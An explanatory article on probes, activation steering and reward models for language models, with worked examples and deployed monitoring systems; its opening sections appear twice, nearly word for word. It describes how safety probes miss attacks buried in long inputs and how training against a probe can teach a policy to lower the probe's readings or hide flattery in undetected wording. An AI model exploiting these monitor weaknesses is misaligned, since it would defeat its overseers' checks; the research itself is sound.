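# Probes, activation steering and reward models: how to classify methods that use a model's internal representations to shape its behaviour

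## What are probes, steering vectors and reward models?

Probes, steering vectors and reward models are tools for finding out what a neural network represents and for changing how it behaves. Researchers apply them mostly to large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, which take in text and continue it piece by piece. A probe extracts information from the numbers that a network computes as it runs. A steering vector changes those numbers. A reward model scores what the network writes, and a training procedure then adjusts the network so that its later outputs score higher. The tools are fairly easy to tell apart when used separately, but people also combine them. For example, a probe can supply the score used in training, and a steering vector can act on a model that is still being trained. It is much harder to decide what to call these combinations or which known failures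 to expect from them.

### Weights, activations and directions

A neural network contains two sorts of numbers, called weights and activations. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate results that the network computes afresh from each input as it produces an output. A researcher who edits an activation therefore affects a single run of the model, while an edit to a weight affects every run from then on.

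Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that first cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list then passes through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 of them. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a part known as an MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its result to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another through it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the total after layer ℓ is

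h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h_0 is the list the token started with. In small models the list has hundreds of entries, and in large ones it can have tens of thousands. After the last layer the model turns the final total into a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and starts again.

The activation h that a researcher probes or steers is often this running total, taken at one layer and one token. Layers pass information to later layers by adding to the total, and a researcher can do the same by adding a list of numbers at, say, layer 20. Elhage and colleagues note that information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it.

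A concept like "this is flattery" may not correspond to a single entry in such a list. Researchers looked for single neurons that track one concept and found some, but many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts (surveyed in Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). For the residual stream, there is also a mathematical reason not to expect single entries to match concepts. If you rotated the whole space, together with all the weights that interact with it, the model would behave exactly as before, so the individual coordinates have no special role.

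The usual alternative is that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of many coordinates. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. If a direction is written as a unit vector v (a vector of length 1), the projection of an activation h onto it is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It measures how far h extends along v, and it can be negative. As Barez and colleagues formulate it, the hypothesis is that the projection onto a concept's direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction changes the model's behaviour in the corresponding way. Linear probes rely on the first claim and steering on the second, and a direction could satisfy one without the other.

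A strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that all concepts are represented as directions, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions. A weak version holds only that some concepts are. The weak version has good support, since linear probes and single-direction steering have succeeded on many models and concepts, but there are many counterexamples to the strong version. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi et al., 2025) points to networks that represent the state of a game board in a highly nonlinear way, and stresses that even the well-supported parts remain a hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses, which differ over which representations they count as the same.

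*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a standard worry that a model must represent far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions probably aren't all at right angles to one another. If so, steering along one direction also slightly changes the readings on others. It is safest to take "the honesty direction" to mean a direction that tracked honesty reasonably well on the examples researchers tested.

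### The three methods

A probe is a small predictor that takes a model's activations as input and estimates some property. In the classic set-up, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes as the definition, a researcher trains the probe after the main network has finished training and its weights are fixed. They run the network on texts with known labels, store the activations, and fit a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations alone. The property can be as simple as a word's part of speech, or it can be of more practical use to developers. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), for example, fits probes that flag claims a model has probably made up. A linear probe computes v · h + b, where v · h is the projection described above (if v has length 1) and b is a constant offset. A further step can convert the result into a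 probability, though making that probability trustworthy takes separate work. A probe that predicts well is evidence that the activations contain the information, but not, by itself, that the model uses it.

A steering vector is a list of numbers, the same length as the activation, that someone adds to the activation while the model runs. Researchers commonly compute one by averaging the activations from texts that show a concept and subtracting the average from texts that don't. In *Representation Engineering*, an early and influential paper, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) describe two basic operations. One adds or subtracts the vector, scaled up or down for a stronger or weaker effect. The other removes the part of the activation that lies along the vector. Later layers then work from the altered activation, which changes the text, ideally in the intended way. In this basic form the weights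 never change, so the old behaviour returns when the engineer stops adding the vector. Zou and colleagues also warn that a direction that is good for reading a concept may be poor at controlling it.

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. Some tasks don't need one, because a program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, but no such program exists for checking whether a reply is tactful or clear. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual solution. Developers collect pairs of responses, with a judgement of which is better in each pair, and train a language model to give the preferred response the higher score. The trained model can then score responses that no human has looked at. The score approximates human judgement, with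 some errors, and doesn't change any model until a training procedure uses it.

That procedure is normally reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The model being trained is called the policy. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, which differ because it draws each token at random from its probabilities. Each response then receives a reward, and an update rule changes the weights slightly to make the tokens in high-scoring responses more probable and those in low-scoring ones less probable. This cycle repeats many times with new prompts. The policy isn't shown correct answers and receives only a number for each response it produces, so a response it never produces can't be rewarded.

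An obvious danger is that the policy finds responses which score well because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, most often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, training maximises, on average over prompts and sampled responses,

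reward − β × KL(policy, reference),

where β sets the price. In practice the penalty is often estimated token by token, as β times the difference between the logarithms of the two models' probabilities for the token.

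## What are probes, steering vectors and reward models?

Probes, steering vectors and reward models are tools for finding out what a neural network represents and for changing how it behaves. Researchers apply them mostly to large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, which take in text and continue it piece by piece. A probe reads information from the numbers a network computes as it runs, and a steering vector changes those numbers. A reward model scores what the network writes, and a training procedure then adjusts the network so that its later outputs score higher. The tools are easy to tell apart when used separately, but people also combine them. For example, a probe can supply the score that drives training, and a steering vector can act on a model that is still learning. It is then much less obvious what to call the result or which known failures to expect.

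### Weights, activations and directions

A neural network contains two sorts of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are adjusted during training and then stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate results the network computes from a particular input. Editing an activation therefore affects a single run of the model, while editing a weight affects every run from then on.

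Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that first cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list then passes through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 of them. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a part known as an MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its result to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another through it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the total after layer ℓ is

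h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h_0 is the list the token started with. In small models the list may have hundreds of entries, and in large ones it can have tens of thousands. After the last layer the model turns the final total into a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and starts again.

The activation h that a researcher probes or steers is often this running total, taken at one layer and one token. Because layers communicate by adding to the total, a researcher can also add a list of numbers to it, for example at layer 20. These numbers combine with the layers' own contributions, and Elhage and colleagues note that information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it.

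A concept like flattery probably doesn't have its own entry in such a list, one that goes up whenever the model flatters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers looked for single neurons like this, but many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. For the residual stream, there is also a mathematical reason not to expect single entries to match concepts. The model would behave exactly the same if one rotated the whole space together with all the weights that interact with it, so the individual coordinates have no special status.

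The usual alternative is that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of many coordinates. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. If v is a unit vector (a vector of length 1) in that direction, the projection of an activation h onto it is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of h and v. The projection measures how far h extends along v, and it can be negative. As Barez and colleagues formulate it, the hypothesis makes two claims about a concept's direction. The first is that the projection onto it approximately measures how strongly the concept is present. The second is that adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction changes the model's behaviour in the corresponding way. Linear probes rely on the first claim and steering relies on the second, and a direction could satisfy one without the other.

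In its strong version, the linear representation hypothesis is that models represent all concepts as directions, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions. The weak version is that they represent at least some concepts this way. There is good evidence for the weak version, since linear probes and single-direction steering have succeeded on many models and concepts, but there are many counterexamples to the strong one. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, point to a network that represents the state of a game board in a highly nonlinear way, and they stress that even the well-supported parts remain a hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they count as the same.

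*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes another common concern, that a model must represent far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so their directions probably overlap instead of being orthogonal. Steering along one direction then slightly changes the readings on others. It is safest to read "the honesty direction" as "a direction that tracked honesty reasonably well on the examples tested".

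### The three methods

A probe is a small predictor that takes a model's activations as input and estimates some property. In the classic set-up, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes as the definition, researchers train the probe after the main network has finished training and its weights are fixed. They run the network on texts with known labels, store the activations, and fit a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations alone. The property can be as simple as a word's part of speech. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues fit probes that flag claims a model has probably made up. A linear probe computes v · h + b, where v · h is the projection described above (if v has length 1) and b is a constant offset. A further step can convert the result into a probability, though making that probability trustworthy takes separate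 work. A probe that predicts well is evidence that the information can be recovered from the activations, but its accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

A steering vector is a list of numbers, the same length as the activation, that someone adds to the activation while the model runs. Researchers commonly compute one by averaging activations from texts that show a concept and subtracting the average from texts that do not. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes two basic operations, among others: adding or subtracting the vector, scaled for a stronger or weaker effect, and removing the part of the activation that lies along the vector. Later layers then work from the altered activation, which changes the text, ideally in the intended way. In this basic form the weights never change, so the original behaviour returns when the engineer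 stops adding the vector. Zou and colleagues also warn that a method that is good for reading a concept may be poor at controlling it.

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better. Some tasks don't need one because a program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, but no such program exists for checking whether a reply is tactful or clear. As Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually collect pairs of responses, with a judgement of which is better, and train a language model to give the preferred response the higher score. The trained model can then score responses that no human has seen. Its scores approximate human judgement, with some errors, and don't affect another model's behaviour until a training procedure uses them.

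That procedure is normally reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, the policy writes several responses, which differ because it draws each token at random from its probabilities. Each response then receives a numerical score, called a reward. An update rule changes the weights slightly, so that the tokens in high-scoring responses become more probable and the tokens in low-scoring ones less probable. This cycle repeats many times with new prompts. The policy doesn't need to be shown correct answers, but it receives rewards only for responses it produces.

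An obvious danger is that the policy drifts towards responses which score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, training maximises, on average over prompts and sampled responses,

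reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where β sets the price. In practice developers often estimate the penalty token by token, as β times the difference between the logarithms of the two models' probabilities for the token. Suppose the reference model gave some token a probability of 0.25 and the policy now gives it 0.5. The difference in (natural) logarithms is about 0.69, so with β at 0.1 that token costs the policy about 0.07 of reward. If the new wording earns more than that, training can still move towards it. The penalty does nothing to correct the reward model's mistakes. It limits how far the policy can travel in pursuit of them.

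### One activation, three uses

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. A model has just answered a user's question, and its activation at some layer is h = (3, 1). We assume that the unit direction v = (0.6, 0.8) tracks flattery.

The probe computes the projection: 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A developer can log that number or raise an alarm if it passes some threshold. The probe doesn't change the model's answer.

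To steer, the developer subtracts 2.6 times v from the activation while the model runs. Since 2.6v is (1.56, 2.08), the new activation is (1.44, −1.08), and the flattery reading, its projection onto v, is now 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0. The projection onto (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v, stays at 1.8. Both coordinates changed, though, which can affect other concepts that depend on them. If a second concept lay along (1, 0), its reading would drop from 3 to 1.44, an unintended fall of more than half. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the directions for different concepts can be much closer to perpendicular, which makes the unintended change correspondingly smaller.

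The last use puts the projection into the training reward and leaves the activation unchanged. Suppose the answer was correct and earned a task reward of 1, and the developer deducts 0.2 times the projection. The deduction is 0.52, which leaves a reward of 0.48. Reinforcement learning compares rewards across answers, so that figure means little on its own. Suppose the policy also produced a second correct answer, plainer in tone, with an activation of (1, 0). Its projection is 0.6, so its deduction is 0.12 and its reward is 0.88. The two answers would have tied without the deductions, but now the update makes the plainer one more probable. Over many such updates, the weights themselves change. The developer hopes the policy will flatter less, but it might also end up with activations in which the same flattery gives a lower projection.

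*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lays out a few more decisions that a working version needs. A response has an activation at every token, so the developer has to sum the scores, average them or take the largest. A negative projection would turn the deduction into a bonus, so the paper's formula first passes the score through a function whose output is never negative. The activations can come from the policy itself, a frozen copy of it, or another model that reads the policy's text.

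With the same vector v, we can therefore log the 2.6, subtract that component from the activation or use it as a penalty in the reward. This makes it hard to classify methods as "probe", "steering" or "reward model". Zou and colleagues find a vector for reading a concept and also use it to control the model. Prasad and colleagues run probes on a base model's activations and use the probes' scores as rewards for the model in training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses small classifiers on top of a frozen language model to estimate the probability that a response meets a given criterion, and those probabilities supply the reward, so each classifier is a probe that serves as a reward model.

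The same method can fit more than one of these labels, because they describe different things. A probe is a measuring instrument, steering is an intervention on activations, and a reward model is a source of training signal. Hearing that a developer "uses a probe for deception" tells us how the developer gets a number, but not whether the developer logs it, uses it to trigger a change to the activations or includes it in the reward.

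## Which questions separate one method from another?

To place a method, ask five questions about it:

1. Does it read activations, write them (change them while the model runs), or do neither?
2. Does it act during training or at inference time, when people use the trained model and its weights no longer change?
3. If it reads activations, what does the reading drive? It could be a report, a choice among outputs, a scalar reward (one number per response), a differentiable loss (one whose gradient flows back through the activations into the weights), or a write.
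4. What stays changed afterwards, the weights or nothing?
5. Whose activations does it read?

The same list of numbers can serve for both reading and writing. *RoboIRS* (2026), a paper on steering the models that control robots, describes a linear classifier that distinguishes activations in successful attempts at a task from those in failed ones. The classifier's weights also serve as a steering direction. If w is these weights and h is the activations, computing w · h is reading, and adding a multiple of w to h is writing.

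### Reading and writing

Adding a fixed vector only writes to the activation, since the same vector is added whatever the activation is. Removing the component along a direction requires reading the activation first to determine how much to remove. The two flattery answers from the earlier example had projections of 2.6 and 0.6 onto v. Subtracting 2.6v from both brings the flattering answer's projection to 0 but pushes the plainer one's to −2.0, well past neutral. If the engineer measures each projection and subtracts that amount, both end at 0.

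*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) sorts interventions by how much the change they make to activations depends on the model's current state. Order-zero methods use a fixed vector, although a controller may vary its strength. Order-one methods apply a correction that grows with a projection of the current activation. Order-two methods estimate the region where the model's activations normally lie and move stray activations back towards it.

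Conditional activation steering (CAST) counts as order zero in this scheme, even though it reads the model's activations. It compares the prompt's activation with a "condition" direction and, if the similarity crosses a threshold, applies a fixed vector for the whole generation. The similarity therefore determines whether CAST steers, but not how strongly.

Many methods neither read nor write activations in this sense. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers changes activations only as a side effect of changing the weights. A reward computed by running code tests doesn't involve activations.

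### Fitting and acting

A developer can fit a probe or a vector long before using it. *STR* (2026), a paper on reducing the side effects of steering, treats fitting the direction v as a separate step from adding αv to an activation, where α is the strength.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a simple case with 100 prompts, some of which the researchers labelled "derail". They compute v as a difference of means from half of the 100 prompts. They then add αv at layer 40, at every token, while the model answers the other half, so fitting ends before steered generation begins. A run with α = 0 serves as a control.

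The word "trained" is ambiguous here because it can describe either a steering vector or the model it steers. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) lists the choices a developer faces with a trained steering vector, including the training objective, the form of the intervention and where in the network to apply it. Producing such a vector can take a long optimisation. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes BiPO, which uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes preferred answers more likely when added and less likely when subtracted. The model's weights stay frozen throughout, so only the vector is trained, and it acts at inference time.

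Conversely, Prasad and colleagues fit probes to activations from a base model with fixed weights, then use them to help train a policy. The question "Does it act during training?" is therefore about how the probe or vector is used, and how it was fitted is a separate question.

How much the model changes between fitting and acting also matters. After a week of training, its activations may be quite different from those the probe was fitted on. In some of their experiments on image classifiers, Fel and colleagues recompute the concept direction every 100 training steps, so fitting and acting alternate.

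### What the reading drives

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work under separate headings for probing and for reward modelling from internal representations. It lists linear probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly under probing, and a classifier that predicts answer correctness from the model's "latent thoughts" under reward modelling. The two measurements are nearly the same. I would separate the methods by how the prediction is used, since logging a correctness score has very different consequences from using it in a training reward.

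A method that only reports what it reads from the model's representations leaves the output unchanged until a person or another program acts on the report. A method that uses the reading to choose among outputs changes what the user sees, but not how the model computed any of the candidates. For example, Wehner and colleagues mention a method that first changes the representations by steering at several strengths, then reads them with a probe to select the most truthful answer.

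Rewards and differentiable losses are harder to tell apart, because both change the weights and both can start from the same probe score. Suppose training charges the policy a cost c for flattery, computed from its own activations. Fel and colleagues split the gradient of the average cost into two parts. If we leave out the sum over tokens, it is

average of [c × gradient of log π(response)] + average of [gradient of c for that same response],

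where π(response) is the probability that the policy gives to the response. Training moves the weights against this gradient. The first part is the update from the flattery example, which makes the plainer answer more probable. The second part holds the wording fixed. It changes the weights so that the same flattering answer produces an activation with a smaller projection onto v.

The score is "detached" if the developer uses it only as a number, which leaves only the first part, and "attached" if gradients also flow through it, in which case both parts apply. Training can therefore lower the reading of an attached score directly, without changing the output. Detaching the score removes that route, but Fel and colleagues point out that it doesn't freeze the reader, because the policy's activations still shift whenever its weights do.

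When a method uses a reading to control a write, it is often best to answer the five questions separately for each stage. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a classifier first checks whether the input concerns shutdown. If it does, the system tries up to five steering strengths and picks the smallest that meets its conditions on how the response changes. A single label for the whole pipeline would hide that the detector and the steering direction can fail independently.

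### What stays changed, and whose activations

Steering at inference time doesn't change the weights, though text the model wrote under steering stays in the conversation and influences what comes next. Deleting a probe after using it in reinforcement learning doesn't restore the old weights.

Some interventions exist in both forms. Wehner and colleagues note that adding a steering vector in an MLP layer is equivalent to adding it to the layer's bias, a list of constants that belongs to the weights. Removing a direction works similarly. If a matrix W writes into the residual stream, an engineer can replace it with

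W − v vᵀ W,

and the new matrix never writes anything along v. For any input x it gives Wx minus the part of Wx that lies along v, which is what an engineer would get by removing that part at run time. The behaviour can be the same either way, but only the run-time edit can be on for one user and off for another.

The gradient above depends on the reader model, the model whose activations the method reads. If the reader model is a frozen copy of the policy or a separate model, its weights don't depend on the policy's, so the second part of the gradient is zero. The policy can then lower the reading only by changing what it writes. The new text might be less flattering, or it might contain flattery in wording that the method doesn't detect.

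When a method writes a vector into a model's activations, it also matters which model the vector came from. Two models generally have different activation spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so a vector fitted on one is meaningless in the other unless it is translated. Wehner and colleagues cite work that transfers a toxicity steering vector from a smaller model to a larger one by mapping it into the larger model's activation space.

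### Four plain cases

| Method | Reads or writes? | When does it act? | What does the reading drive? | What stays changed? | Whose activations does it read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring probe | Reads | Inference time | A report | Nothing | Usually those of the model in use |
| Steering vector added at inference time | Writes | Inference time | Nothing, as there is no reading | Nothing | None |
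| Standard reward model | Reads, but not the policy's activations | Training | A scalar reward | The policy's weights | Its own, as it processes the response |
| Probe reward (detached score) | Reads | Training | A scalar reward | The policy's weights | Those of the policy, a frozen copy or another model |

The standard reward model is itself a network and computes its score from its own activations, so its entry may look odd to readers who think of reward models as judging text. On these questions, it differs from a probe reward at most in which model's activations produce the score.

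The table describes typical uses. A reward model can also act at inference time, for example by picking the best of several candidate answers, without changing any weights.

### How published schemes sort the same methods

In this literature, the split between reading and writing goes back to Zou and colleagues, who divide representation engineering into "reading" and "control". They also use the split to grade evidence. If a direction predicts a concept well, that shows only a correlation. To show a causal effect, a researcher has to stimulate or suppress the direction and see whether behaviour changes. Removing the direction and measuring the loss of performance tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it afterwards tests whether it is sufficient. A monitoring probe with excellent accuracy has passed only the correlation test, though that may be enough for monitoring.

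Bartoszcze and colleagues keep the same two steps in their survey and put probing under reading. The scheme handles the first two rows of the table easily, but "control" is too broad. Zou and colleagues count three things as controllers: a fixed vector; a contrast vector, which they compute for each input by running it under two opposed prompts and taking the difference; and a set of small weight matrices, which they train to move the model's activations towards steered targets, a method they name LoRRA. Developers can merge these matrices into the model, leaving nothing to switch on at inference time, so "control" includes permanent changes as well as ones that end with the run. A probe reward falls between reading and control, because the model changes as a result of a reading taken with a vector, but nobody applies the vector to the activations.

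Wehner and colleagues surveyed more than 130 papers and described a longer pipeline. In the identification step, a researcher finds how the model represents a concept and produces a "concept operator", usually a vector but sometimes a matrix. The researcher can do this by comparing activations on contrasting inputs, by optimising for desired outputs, or by learning a large dictionary of features without labels and looking for the right one. In the control step, the researcher uses the operator to modify either activations or weights.

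The survey's classification separates fitting from acting better than the other published schemes. It shows that BiPO and the plain difference-of-means method find the vector differently but use it in the same way. The difference-of-means method and LoRRA both start from contrasting inputs, but only LoRRA changes the model's weights. Researchers can also use probes in the identification step. In inference-time intervention, for example, they train a probe on each attention head (one of several working in parallel in an attention layer), choose the heads where the probes are most accurate, and use those probes' weights as steering vectors.

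The survey by Wehner and colleagues reasonably covers only methods that control behaviour, and discusses monitoring probes as a neighbouring technique. Its omission of the probe reward is more awkward. A probe reward uses a concept operator to change weights, but a detached one doesn't fit the survey's definition of weight steering. The survey defines weight steering by the steered activations that the new weights produce, whereas a detached probe reward reinforces some outputs over others without setting a target for activations. The survey also has a category for training towards desired outputs, but the methods there learn from datasets of good outputs, not from a probe's score.

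The boundaries aren't strict. The survey's criteria require a method to identify a representation of the concept, but the survey includes methods that push activations on harmful inputs towards random noise without using a concept operator.

IBM's *Steering Controls*, part of the documentation for the company's AI Steerability 360 toolkit, classifies methods by which part of the system they alter. Input control edits the prompt. Structural control edits the weights or the architecture. State control edits hidden states, such as activations, at inference time. Output control changes how the model's token probabilities turn into text. Each category has conditions on what the method may change, whether the change persists and what access the engineer needs. For state control, the weights must stay fixed, and the old behaviour must return once the engineer removes the code that edits the activations.

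An engineer can use this scheme to see what they would have to undo. For instance, removing a direction at run time is state control, while folding the same removal into the weights is structural control. The scheme also separates two uses of reward models that other schemes group together. IBM lists reward-augmented decoding, in which a reward model influences the choice of tokens during generation, under output control. Using the same reward model in reinforcement learning produces new weights, so the result belongs under structural control.

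Training with a probe reward produces new weights, and so does fine-tuning on example answers. The toolkit puts these methods in the same category because it classifies them by where the change ends up and ignores what supplied the training signal. Anyone worried about whether a probe still works after training needs to know what supplied that signal. A probe used only for monitoring has no category because it changes nothing. If it is used to choose among outputs, it counts as output control, which allows access to hidden states. CAST counts as state control even though it reads the model's activations before changing them, so that label doesn't describe its detector.

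Fel and colleagues consider only training, and they draw a distinction that the five questions miss. A developer can train a model not to *express* a concept, so that the concept doesn't appear in its outputs or activations, or not to *rely* on the concept, so that the model's decision doesn't depend on it. A model can meet one requirement without meeting the other. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to rely on recognising the harm, but its output should contain nothing harmful. A model that screens résumés may represent the applicant's gender internally as long as the score doesn't depend on it. In both kinds of training, the developer adds a penalty for violations to the ordinary training loss, so two penalties could get identical answers to all five questions even though they apply to quite different things.

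Fel and colleagues state that the distinction concerns what the developer asks for, and that training may satisfy the request in some unintended way. Their framework does not cover a steering vector that acts only at inference time, and it treats monitoring as a check on the trained model. The standard reward model and the probe reward both fall under expression, with different reader models. To sort training methods more finely, Fel and colleagues cite work by Bergen and colleagues on several methods that remove an unwanted concept from the learning signal. These methods act through the data, the inputs, the reward or the representation, so a probe reward and steering during training belong to different groups.

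The choice of reader model also depends on whether the developer wants to penalise expression or reliance. For expression in the output, the developer can use any of the possible reader models, because the evidence is in the text. Reliance has to be measured in the model's own computation. For example, an outside model can notice that a résumé mentions gender, but the developer has to examine the screener's computation to find out whether its score depends on that.

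## When does a probe change what a model does at inference time?

A probe changes what a model does only when another part of the system acts on the probe's score. For example, a developer can use the score to block an answer or turn on steering. How well this works depends largely on how accurate the score is.

### Building a probe

A developer starts with labelled examples. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes messages to train a probe to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. At first, particular words matched the labels too closely, so a probe could have scored well by detecting those words. The researchers rewrote their procedure and filtered out messages that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily. The finished probe still classified a question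 about taking a food delivery out through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

The developer then chooses which layers and tokens to read activations from. McKenzie and colleagues compared the layers of Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest) and chose layer 31 of 80. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list, and found that using fewer layers made the probe worse. The right token depends on when the developer needs the prediction. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, wanted to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would answer correctly. They therefore looked for the best token among the last ones in the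 prompt, where the model has already processed the whole question.

For a yes-or-no property, the usual way to fit the probe is logistic regression. The probe turns its score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

and the loss for each example is −log p if the label is "yes" and −log(1 − p) if it is "no". Giving 0.9 to a true "yes" costs about 0.11, while giving 0.9 to a true "no" costs about 2.3, so confident mistakes are expensive. Training adjusts w and b to lower the average loss.

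A text has many tokens, so the probe also needs a way to combine their scores. The simplest way is to average them, but this can fail on long inputs. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and all the other tokens score −1 each. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is +2. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it is −0.94, and the probe misses the request.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. It has two vectors, q and v, and computes

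score = Σ a_t (v · h_t), where a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s).

The weights a_t add up to 1, and a token gets a large weight if its activation extends far along q. McKenzie and colleagues found this only slightly better than plain averaging. It doesn't solve the problem of length, because a million small weights can add up to more than a few large ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on attacks placed among whole code repositories. The averaging probe missed 99% of these attacks and the attention probe missed 88%. A version that takes the highest attention-weighted average from any ten-token window missed only 3%.

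### AUROC and calibration

Researchers usually report a probe's quality as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (with ties counting as half). A value of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means a perfect ranking.

AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a deployed monitor has to use one, often a strict one. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 across six datasets unlike their training data. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of low-stakes conversations, however, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

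This problem is worse when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 queries are attacks, and a monitor has the same rates as before, catching 43% of attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of other queries. It catches 43 attacks and raises 999 false alarms, so about 4% of its alarms are real. Blocking every flagged query would be a bad idea, but giving each one a second check might be reasonable.

If a probe is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are positive. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the probe ranks cases. Halving all of a well-calibrated probe's probabilities would make them badly wrong without changing its AUROC. Lugoloobi and colleagues calibrate with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from scores to outcomes on validation data. Calibration matters little for a single alarm threshold, which a developer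 can tune directly, but it matters a lot when a program weighs the probability against something else, such as money.

### Blocking an answer or asking for a second opinion

The most direct use of a probe is to stop an answer when the probe's score crosses a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues score each exchange continuously while Claude writes, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. They therefore average scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and weight the loss towards the places where the probe's scores for harm are highest. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score without much penalty.

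In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a second classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. Whether the system refuses then depends on a combined score, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In a month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious vulnerability.

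The system uses roughly 40 times less compute than the team's earlier design, in which one language-model classifier checked everything. The probe accounts for only part of this saving. The team had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4 with newer classifiers, a small language model as the first stage and a more efficient pipeline. The final system, which has a probe as its first stage, cut it by a further factor of about 8.

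Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probe needs about a millionth of the computation used by the language-model monitors they compared it with.

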